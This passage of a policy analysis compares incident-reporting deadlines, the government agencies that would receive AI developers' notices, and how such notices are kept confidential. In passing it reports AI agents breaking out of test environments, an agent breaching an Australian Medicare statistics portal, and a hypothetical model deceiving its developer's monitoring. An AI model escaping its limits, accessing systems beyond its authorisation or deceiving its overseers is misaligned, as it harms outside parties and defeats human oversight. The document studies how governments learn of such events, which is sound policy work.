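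| US bank rule | 36 hours | Determines that a notifiable incident has occurred | Its main federal banking regulator | None specified |
| New York financial rule | 72 hours; 24 hours for an extortion payment | Determines that an incident has occurred; makes the payment | Department of Financial Services | Updates; a written explanation of any payment within 30 days |
| GDPR (EU personal data) | 72 hours, where feasible | Becomes aware of the breach | National data protection authority | Missing details in phases |
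| NIS2 (EU essential services) | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification | Becomes aware of a significant incident | National incident response team or other authority | Final report within a month of the notification |
| DORA (EU finance) | 4 hours, and within 24 hours of awareness | Classifies the incident as major | National financial supervisor | Second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after that |

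CIRCIA will have the widest reach of the American rules, covering companies in 16 sectors, including energy and water. The statute bars CISA from requiring a report sooner than 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The report must cover the affected systems, the dates, the effect on operations and, if known, the weaknesses the attacker exploited. Like the state AI laws, the act does not cover certain tests, in this case break-ins that the system's owner commissioned. It also does not cover a hacker's threat to disrupt systems in order to extort the victim.

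CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish them. It held more town halls on the proposal in June 2026, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still under review on November 10, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

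Unlike the other rules, the SEC's requires public reports. A company can postpone its report only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The SEC requires companies to make the decision that starts the four days "without unreasonable delay". Gerding (2024), then the head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, explained in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* that a company may have to file before it knows an incident's full impact. The company must then say so in the filing and amend it later.

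The 36-hour bank rule, in force since 2022, requires the least. It covers incidents that have seriously disrupted a bank's services or are reasonably likely to, and it prescribes no form, so a telephone call is enough. The Department of Financial Services, which will also receive reports under the RAISE Act, enforces New York's financial rule, section 500.17 of the state's cyber security regulation.

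In Europe, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts breaches unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk and requires companies that file after 72 hours to give reasons. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities treats a company as "aware" once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, so the 72 hours start under a standard similar to reasonable belief. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the period to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state implements it through its own law. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, leaves its deadlines to separate technical standards.

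### One event under every rule

Suppose an engineer discovers an intrusion at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027. By noon on Thursday, March 4, an assessment gives the company good reason to believe that a reportable incident has occurred. At noon on Tuesday, March 9, its executives judge the incident serious. The table applies all ten rules to this event, although no real company is subject to all of them. It assumes that the event meets each rule's definition and includes the weekend when counting hours.

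| Rule | Runs from | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Thursday | Friday, March 5, noon; fuller notification Sunday, March 7, noon |
| GDPR | Thursday | Sunday, March 7, noon |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Thursday | Sunday, March 7, noon |
| RAISE Act (AI) | Thursday | Sunday, March 7, noon |
| EU Code of Practice (AI), serious cyber breach | Thursday | Tuesday, March 9 |
| DORA | Tuesday | Tuesday, March 9, 4 p.m. |
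| US bank rule | Tuesday | Wednesday, March 10, midnight |
| New York financial rule | Tuesday | Friday, March 12, noon |
| SEC | Tuesday | Monday, March 15 |
| SB 53 (AI) | Monday | Tuesday, March 16 |

DORA has the shortest period in the table, four hours, but its report is due two days after the 72-hour reports. If the executives had taken three more weeks to decide, the DORA, SEC and two American financial deadlines would have been three weeks later, and the others would not have changed.

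Several of these dates are debatable. A strict data protection authority might decide that the company was aware on Monday, making its GDPR report due on Thursday. A banking regulator might treat Thursday's assessment as the determination. California does not define "discovering," which could allow a later deadline, since the company would have until March 24 if the period began on March 9.

DORA's 24-hour limit also doesn't apply in this example. Under the technical standards, a firm that takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major must report it within four hours of classifying it.

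### How short deadlines have worked

The best figures come from disclosures under the SEC's rule, which took effect in December 2023. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted 26 companies that had reported under it by early 2025. The median time from detecting an incident to disclosing it was 4.5 business days, and the mean was 7.88 because a few companies took much longer. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, although the rule starts the clock only when a company decides that the incident is material. For most of these companies, control over the starting date did not lead to long delays. The count leaves out companies that never decided their incident was material, and delay or silence would matter most in those cases.

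Filing quickly limited what companies could report. Only seven of the 26 companies named a material impact in their first filing. Thirteen amended their filings, and two of those added a material impact. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, reported an incident in December 2023 and said it did not yet know the full scope. SEC staff asked for more, and the company's amendment a month later described the incident in greater detail but named no additional material impact. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that amendments often left unclear when the company had learned the new information.

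Early reports can also be wrong. One of the companies in Debevoise's count blamed a foreign state for an attack, then corrected this to a criminal group. In a more serious case from before the rule, Flagstar, a bank, announced in January 2021 that it had no evidence of access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that attackers had taken customers' names and social security numbers. Flagstar paid a $3.5 million penalty in 2024 without admitting or denying the findings.

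Companies reported too much as well as too little. Some used the SEC's mandatory item for incidents they considered immaterial or had not yet assessed, and in a May 2024 statement Gerding asked them to use a voluntary item instead. Debevoise found that 17 companies had used the mandatory item before the statement and nine did so in the rest of the year, while voluntary reports rose from six to 28. Clear labelling seems to have moved doubtful cases to the voluntary item without discouraging companies from reporting them. Britain had a similar problem after the GDPR took effect in 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to an official, that they had nothing to report. Critics of CISA's proposal feared that its broad definition would flood the agency with minor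 incidents, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Regulators can penalize late reports more easily when the deadline doesn't start with the company's own decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for late reporting of a breach in which criminals obtained the details of more than 4,000 customers. The company learned of the breach on January 13, 2019 and reported it on February 7, so the authority could show that the report was 22 days late. Under the SEC's rule, officials would first have to prove that the company should have made its decision sooner.

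Duplicate reporting is a standing complaint. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, a panel convened by the Government Accountability Office heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Congress tried to limit this duplication in CIRCIA by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it already sends a substantially similar report to another federal agency in a similar time. The exemption applies only after the two agencies have signed an agreement to share reports. The same chapter of the code also requires any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying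 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

### Which lessons hold for a capability finding

Companies' fairly prompt reports to the SEC are weak evidence that an AI developer would promptly report a dangerous capability. Of the companies that Debevoise counted, 65 per cent disclosed a disruption to their operations, which customers and suppliers may well have noticed anyway. Attackers also sometimes publish what they have stolen. When a developer finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, there is no intruder to reveal it and no outage for customers to notice, so if the deadline starts with the executives' decision, they could postpone it for months without anyone outside knowing.

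Starting the deadline at reasonable belief works better for cyber incidents, but the date of that belief is hard to determine when evidence builds up gradually. Suppose that on March 1 a model solves far more laboratory problems than its predecessor. On March 11 outside biologists disagree about what this means, and on March 29 a study with novices ends with a modest positive result. The company could defend any of those dates as the day it came to believe the model was dangerous.

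A rule could avoid the dispute by measuring the deadline from a step in testing that leaves a dated record, such as a score above a preset level. It could then combine two limits, as DORA does, but make the outer one firm. For example, notice might be due five days after executives decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and no later than 30 days after the first score above the preset level. If the score came on March 1 and the executives decided on March 10, notice would be due on March 15. If they were still debating at the end of the month, a notice marked as provisional would be due on March 31. The SEC's experience supports that marking, since companies kept reporting uncertain incidents once they had a separate place to report them.

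Deadlines measured in hours make less sense for notices about AI capabilities than for cyber incident reports. A fast cyber report lets CISA warn other organizations that the same attacker may be targeting. A capability confined to a developer's own computers usually poses no immediate threat, and officials are more likely to need weeks to question the evidence and prepare. Extra days would also let the developer put useful information in its first notice. Short deadlines make more sense when the public can already use the model or somebody has stolen its weights.

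A model release, unlike a cyber incident, also happens on a date the developer chooses. A capability rule could therefore require notice at least 30 days before release, which would guarantee officials a minimum time to act. This rule would miss models that the developer never releases, so it would have to supplement a deadline that runs from testing.

The volume of reports should be a smaller problem than it is for CISA, because there are few frontier developers and each trains a limited number of models. Unclear procedures are a more likely cause of failure, as in the Flagstar case, where the SEC found that the bank's procedures lacked guidance on how to judge whether an incident was material and who was responsible for deciding. A developer that promises notice in its framework but leaves those points open could miss a deadline even if no one decided to withhold the information.

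## The agencies that receive notices, their staff and expertise

A notice is useful only if the official who receives it can tell whether the finding is serious, or knows whom to ask. A few possible recipients can test a model themselves, but others can do little more than read the developer's account. Expertise also varies by subject, so the best agency to notify about a hacking finding may be a poor choice for a finding about pathogens.

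### CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law allows, but the order kept the existing legal definition for the time being.

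The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page makes CAISI the industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial models. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its staff would understand a notice about a biological threshold because they evaluate models for the same risk. But the mandate doesn't list receiving notices as a task and gives CAISI no power to require them. A developer would probably send a notice to the people it already works with.

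CAISI has little money for this work. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, published by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software, puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million and considers that far too little. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year with overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Every company that California counts as a large frontier developer has more than thirty times that much revenue.

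The administration has partly accepted this criticism. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

Politics may also limit what CAISI can tell the public. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings, and asked the White House to let publication continue where possible. NIST's page lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report, so CAISI did not stop entirely.

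### The cyber, nuclear and intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, is probably the best judge of a finding about hacking. Its staff hold security clearances and can compare a model's hacking skills with those of foreign intelligence services. The agency keeps its budget and staff numbers secret.

The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a formal role in testing. It told the agency, the Treasury and CISA to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could hand over a model and not learn everything the government found. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had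 decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the standard it uses.

CISA has the clearest mandate to receive reports of cyber incidents, although its mandatory reporting rule isn't yet in force. Mascellino reported that in November the agency expanded its voluntary reporting form with detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The form suits a break-in by an AI agent better than a test result, which has no attacker or victim. CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025.

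The expertise an agency needs to judge a report of a model escaping depends partly on why models escape. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes recent failures at AI companies to faulty test environments that years-old cyber security standards could have prevented. If that is right, CISA already has much of the expertise it needs to judge such reports. The argument doesn't apply to a biological finding, where the test environment may have worked perfectly.

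The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, is the obvious recipient of notices about nuclear weapons. Its scientists can compare a model's answers with classified weapons knowledge, and Anthropic began working with them on such tests in 2024. OpenAI has promised to consult "appropriate US government actors" about nuclear risks, which would most naturally mean this agency.

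No single agency has the same position for biology, where expertise is spread across the health, defence and homeland security departments and their laboratories. NIST's page lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies among CAISI's partners, but doesn't name the health department, which would have to prepare hospitals for an outbreak. The list isn't exhaustive, and CAISI could still call the health department, but a written arrangement would be more reliable in an emergency.

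### The October 2026 task force

In October 2026 the federal government began to build a reporting channel specifically for AI developers. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with four leaders who report to him and his chief of staff:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
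- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, and has 120 days from then, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The president's science advisers were to write a report for the task force on cyber security, biosecurity and control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

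Michael's job is to design the system through which companies warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but their first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force builds on an accord that Trump signed with AI executives in September and called "morally binding". No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its model has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

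Developers may also be wary of the officials who receive their notices. Ferguson's agency sues companies for deceiving consumers, so a company's lawyers might review a candid report line by line before sending it.

On October 16, the day after the task force met, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. It lists ten practices, including separate steps for contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the guidance also provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

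NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's action as a control incident when it is significant, breaks the limits the operator set, and was not something the agent was told to do. The agent doesn't have to deceive anyone or affect anyone outside the company. An agent that left its test environment and copied a few files from another organisation would fit this definition, although neither state law clearly covers this case. The agencies also count near misses, meaning events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

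The guidance does not count a jailbreak as a control incident, because a person directed the model to misbehave. The task force's system is meant to include jailbreaks, so companies may have two federal reporting channels with different scopes. The guidance also leaves a common severity scale to future work and asks each company to set its own, which could make it hard for officials to compare ratings across companies.

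Both channels are mainly for reporting events. A finding that a model gives novices significant help with a biological weapon isn't a control incident, since the model did what its testers asked. Michael could cover such findings under "other issues". Until he does, a developer giving advance notice would have to rely on its contacts at CAISI or elsewhere.

NIST has acknowledged some of the gaps. Its report on a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended, lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for further work (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

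### California and New York

In California, notices go to Cal OES, which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the portal for AI reports. The center's staff should be able to understand a report about stolen model weights or a break-in, but for a biological case they would need help from the state's health department or federal scientists. SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to test models, so officials would have to rely largely on the company's report.

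Unlike a research centre, an emergency office already knows how to reach hospitals, police forces and local governments at night. This advantage would matter most after a 24-hour warning of imminent danger.

New York's office, DIGIT, is much newer. Spangler reported in September 2026 that it had made its first full-time hire, a few months before the first incident reports could arrive. Its funding is more secure than that of most new offices because large developers must pay a share of the registration system's cost. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has taken cyber incident reports from banks and insurers for years. But the department's experience is in finance, so DIGIT too would have to ask others about a pathogen.

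### From a state office to a federal agency

Neither state requires its office to pass a developer's report to the federal government. If a company told Cal OES that one of its models had deceived the company's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe more likely, an official would have to recognise that the report mattered nationally, then decide which should receive it: CAISI, CISA, the NSA or the new task force. SB 53 permits the official to share the report but doesn't set a deadline or name a federal recipient.

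The federal rule that an agency must pass a cyber incident report to CISA within 24 hours applies to federal agencies, so it would cover a report made to California only after the state had forwarded it to one of them. California's cyber center also works with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps state and local governments exchange warnings about cyber threats. That network could spread news of an intrusion, but it would be a poor place to share details of a model's weapons knowledge.

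California officials might not share the summaries of internal-use risk at all, because their state's law, unlike New York's, doesn't expressly let them. If a company sent the same summary to both states, federal officials might see it only through New York.

Federal information can also fail to reach state officials. A state official without a security clearance can't read a classified NSA assessment, so Cal OES might be reviewing a company's short description of an incident while federal staff had a much better account of the model. A written agreement between each state and one federal office would help if it named a contact on both sides and set a time limit for passing on reports. Few reports may have gone through the existing route so far. Fischer and Presta found that none of the breakouts up to late November clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident.

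### The EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The AI Office receives much more information than the American state offices do, including Model Reports and detailed incident reports, and it can now evaluate models itself. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they handle many subjects besides the most capable models. That year the Commission also sought contractors, for about €9 million, to help evaluate risks such as weapons and hacking.

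Fischer and Presta report that the office's staff judged OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient, so the staff must have had some idea of what a complete account would include.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. That budget was several times CAISI's and not far below the $100 million that Obernolte wants for CAISI. The institute's researchers test models for biological, chemical and cyber risks, so they could judge most notices. But no British law requires developers to send the institute notices, and it depends on companies' cooperation for access.

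The table compares what each recipient could do with a finding about hacking and one about biology.

| Recipient | How a notice arrives | Finding about hacking | Finding about biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Staff contacts; October 2026 guidance for incidents | Can test the model | Can test the model, without classified information |
| NSA | October 2026 guidance for incidents | Can test the model, with classified information | Outside its main expertise |
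| CISA | Online form; October 2026 guidance for incidents | Can judge a report and takes part in classified testing | Would have to ask others |
| Cal OES | Secure portal | Can judge a report through its cyber center | Would have to ask others |
| DIGIT, New York | Reports due from January 2027 | Can draw on its department's cyber experience | Would have to ask others |
| EU AI Office | Model Reports and an incident form | Can test the model | Can test the model, probably with contractors |
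| UK AI Security Institute | Staff contacts | Can test the model | Can test the model |

### Testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested one model from each company. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before deployment and joint research, and says CAISI renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

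Testing under these agreements has some advantages over notification, though it is not a full substitute. The agency gets its own evidence of what the model does, so it doesn't have to trust the company's summary, and it may discover an ability that the company missed.

But an agency with access to a model learns only what it finds in its own tests. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a model in April, and a two-week evaluation finds nothing alarming. In May the developer finishes a longer study in which novices using the model do much better at planning laboratory work. CAISI doesn't know about this result and may reasonably believe that it has already checked. Unless the agreement also requires the developer to share its own results, the earlier test could leave the government falsely reassured.

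The agreements also focus on models intended for release, so an agency may never see one that the company does not plan to release. An agency can test a model without learning what the company has concluded about it. Unlike access to the model, a notice that a model "requires" stronger protection creates a dated record of the company's own judgement, which officials can later compare with what the company did.

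A developer could send a short notice when its own tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and offer access to the model at the same time. CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute could then check the finding while the developer was still building safeguards. The offer would be much less useful to Cal OES or DIGIT, which don't have teams set up to test models.

### Notice between governments

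Under the Seoul commitments, companies share sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments but not necessarily other governments. If an American model puts people in other countries at risk, those countries may depend on the US government to tell them, or on the company to find the right office on its own.

After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month before emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Whether a notice sent to such an inbox reaches the right officials depends on whoever sorts the messages that day. A published contact for AI incidents in each country would have fixed this cheaply, though not the delay.

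Governments are starting to discuss direct channels, and in September 2026 the United States announced one with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was deliberate. It would be less likely to carry advance notice of a capability. Telling a rival that an unreleased American model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems would give away military information and might encourage the rival to steal the model's weights.

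Britain has proposed a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, which would cover disclosure of risks as well as incidents. "Risks" could include a dangerous capability that hasn't yet harmed anyone, so the compact could go further than the channel between the US and China. Its effect would depend largely on whether it named an office in each country and said when governments had to use it. Governments could also share only the warnings they received, and the British institute relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

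## Confidentiality, trade secrets and dangerous details

Officials need details about the model and its tests to judge a notice. Some of those details could help the developer's rivals or attackers if they spread, and national security law may restrict who can see them. Companies' frameworks tend to list these three reasons for secrecy together, though each applies to different parts of a notice.

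### What a useful notice contains

| Part of the notice | Why officials need it | Commercial value | Use to an attacker | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached, or not ruled out | To know the type and severity of the danger | Low | Low | Unlikely |
| Test design | To check whether the result is credible | Moderate | High if it lists the hardest steps in making a weapon | Likely if it draws on secret weapons knowledge |
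| Scores | To see how strong the ability is | High before release | Low for totals, higher for individual tasks | Possible if a government laboratory ran the test |
| Safeguards | To see how easily someone could misuse the model | Moderate | High if it describes weaknesses | Possible if it draws on secret intelligence |
| Deployment plans | To know how long they have to act | High before release | Low | Unlikely, unless the customer is a military or spy agency |

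Confidential information often loses its commercial value quickly. A rival would like to know an unreleased model's release date and scores, but the developer will usually publish both within months. Training methods stay valuable for longer, but officials rarely need them to judge a finding about biological weapons. A developer could therefore leave its most valuable secrets out of a notice without making it much less useful.

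Information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread, can last much longer. Suppose a model can correct the one laboratory mistake that causes most novices to fail. If the developer named the mistake in its notice, readers would learn which step matters most. It could more safely report that the model solved 40 of 50 problems at the hardest stage, compared with 12 for its predecessor. Government biologists would still need to see the problems to judge the test, but the developer could send those separately to a few named people.

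In 2025, Anthropic planned to share its confidential list of weapons capabilities with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Once an institute had the list, a notice could have referred to an item by number without describing the capability.

Classification mostly affects who may receive a notice and how. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test results are not normally classified. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which the Atomic Energy Act restricts even when someone outside government works it out. A developer with such a finding would have to use cleared staff and secure systems, but it could still tell the Energy Department. Classification may therefore justify not notifying a state office or a foreign government, but it is a poor reason to notify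 no one.

### Protection in California

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government records: critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from employees. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify a new limit on public access. The California Legislature's justification was that disclosure "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and it did not mention trade secrets. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but amendments replaced this requirement with one for confidential summaries.

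The exemption does not clearly cover advance notice. If a developer voluntarily told Cal OES that an unreleased model gave novices significant help with a biological weapon, its letter would not be an incident report or, in most cases, a summary of internal-use risk. To withhold it, Cal OES would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for records where the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. Cal OES would probably succeed, but the developer could not be sure beforehand.

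SB 53's need-to-know rule covers reports on internal use but not incident reports. Before officials share an incident report with another part of government, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cyber security and national security. They don't need the developer's consent, and they can share a report despite those risks if they think another agency needs it.

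The public will get only the annual anonymised report on incidents, from which Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or public safety. The attorney general must produce a similar report on what employees have disclosed. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, which are the closest documents to advance notice, so the public might never learn even how many were submitted.

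Anonymity will also be hard to maintain with so few developers. If Cal OES reviewed one incident in a year and newspapers had already covered it, readers could identify the company. Officials might respond by making the report too vague to be useful.

### Protection in New York

New York's protections are slightly looser than California's. *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires DIGIT to take "reasonable" precautions to limit internal-use reports to staff "authorized to know" the information. Before sharing a report, DIGIT "may consider" the same risks that California's officials must consider. Reports it shares with other government bodies stay exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law. But that law applies only to New York's state and local bodies, so a federal agency would need an exemption in federal law to withhold a report it received.

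The bill also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use summaries submitted under section 1421 from disclosure, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California put the equivalent duty in its section on transparency, so New York's drafters may have moved the duty without correcting the reference. Someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, though a court would probably follow the legislature's evident purpose. Even if the exemption didn't apply, New York's general exemptions for trade secrets and for records that could endanger life would still protect much of the content.

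New York's annual report could give the public more information than California's. Besides anonymised incidents, it must include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore report how many internal-use summaries it had received and which dangers appeared in them most often.

### Notices volunteered to a federal agency

A developer that gave CAISI advance notice would be doing so voluntarily, and the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would apply to the notice. FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outsiders. In 1992, a federal appeals court decided a similar case, in which the Critical Mass Energy Project sought safety reports that an industry institute had voluntarily given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The court held that an agency may withhold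 commercial information that a company volunteers if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Many lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Court rejected that test. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer can therefore strengthen its claim to the exemption by getting a written promise of confidentiality before it sends the notice.

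Exemption 4 is designed for commercial secrets, and dangerous information may have no commercial value. FOIA has no general exemption for information that could help someone cause harm. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused a request for data and maps showing how far explosions at a naval base in Washington State might reach, because it feared that they would help attackers. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy had relied on covered only records about personnel matters, but left open whether an exemption for law enforcement records might apply.

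Details that are dangerous but neither classified nor commercially valuable therefore have the weakest protection. An agency might argue that test results on an unreleased model are always commercial, and courts read "commercial" broadly. Congress removed this kind of doubt for cyber attacks by exempting CIRCIA reports from FOIA, and it could do the same for notices about AI capabilities.

An exemption from public records law doesn't protect information from hackers. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the data but warned the companies that the hackers might have seen it. An agency that collected every frontier developer's test designs would be a similarly attractive target, which is a good reason to send the most dangerous details to very few offices.

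### Professional secrecy in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national regulators and everyone else who applies the Act to protect business secrets, source code and security interests. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must keep it secure and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a breach, but it could make it harder to establish years later what the officials knew, which would make the company's own records more important.

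Article 78 doesn't stop officials from issuing warnings or exchanging information across borders. The Commission can also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. It could warn the British or American government about a model under such an agreement.

Commentators disagree about how well the article balances secrecy and enforcement. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can claim trade secrecy with little proof, while regulators must meet a high and undefined standard of necessity. Margoni and King (2026) read the Act more favourably. In their reading, it is designed to give sensitive information to narrow audiences and information needed for public accountability to everyone, and it limits secrecy where the public interest requires disclosure.

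The criticism is less persuasive for companies that have signed the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), because they can't redact the AI Office's copy of a Model Report to protect trade secrets. It applies more to access by outside researchers and journalists. They can request documents under EU law on public access, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

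### What the companies keep for themselves to decide

Google's clause makes sharing subject to confidentiality, so an agency that couldn't promise to keep a notice out of public records might receive very little. Google's list of what a notice contains also omits the release date and who will have access, so officials would need to ask for both.

Anthropic has written more detailed rules, but they apply to its published Risk Reports. Under its 2026 policy, the company may remove material from the public version for reasons including legal restrictions, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

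Anthropic plans to share findings on novel chemical and biological threats with policymakers. These findings could be more dangerous than the test results, because they would identify the most worrying ways of making such weapons. The planned recommendations for detecting and responding to these threats could go to a wide audience, but the descriptions of the methods should go only to people who need them to build defences.

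### Showing that a company gave notice

Confidentiality also hides whether a developer gave notice at all. If a company promises to tell a government about a dangerous model and then says nothing in public, outsiders can't tell whether it notified the government privately or broke its promise. They also can't tell whether officials ignored a warning, and independent scientists can't identify flaws in tests they haven't seen.

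Private warnings between companies have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers' practices and described an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and "capabilities of concern". It could not find out how the companies were using the agreement.

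A company could disclose that a notice exists without publishing its contents. For example, it might announce that on May 3 it told CAISI that a model had reached its biological threshold. The announcement would reveal no laboratory method, but thieves would learn whose weights are worth stealing and rivals would learn something about an unreleased product. The company could reduce both risks by delaying the announcement until the model's release, or for a fixed period such as six months if it doesn't plan to release the model.

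The bans on misleading statements in California and New York would make such an announcement somewhat more credible, because a large developer could be fined for falsely claiming to have sent a promised notice. But neither state requires the company to announce anything, and it would not be making a false statement by staying silent.

A dated acknowledgement from the agency, which the company could publish later, would be stronger evidence of notification than the company's word. The company could also publish a cryptographic hash of the notice on the day it sends it. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it would change if even one word of the document changed. If the company added random text to prevent guessing, nobody could work out the contents from the code. An auditor who later saw the notice could recompute the hash to confirm that the company had not rewritten it.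 The hash would not prove that the agency had received the notice.

Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers a Risk Report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect the company's legal rights, so they can check details that an announcement would leave out. The reviewers comment publicly on whether the company's redactions are reasonable and whether they hide a serious disagreement. Anthropic must arrange this review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A heavily redacted account of a biological danger would not by itself require review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust could request a review. Under Google's framework, internal governance bodies regularly check whether the company has followed the framework.

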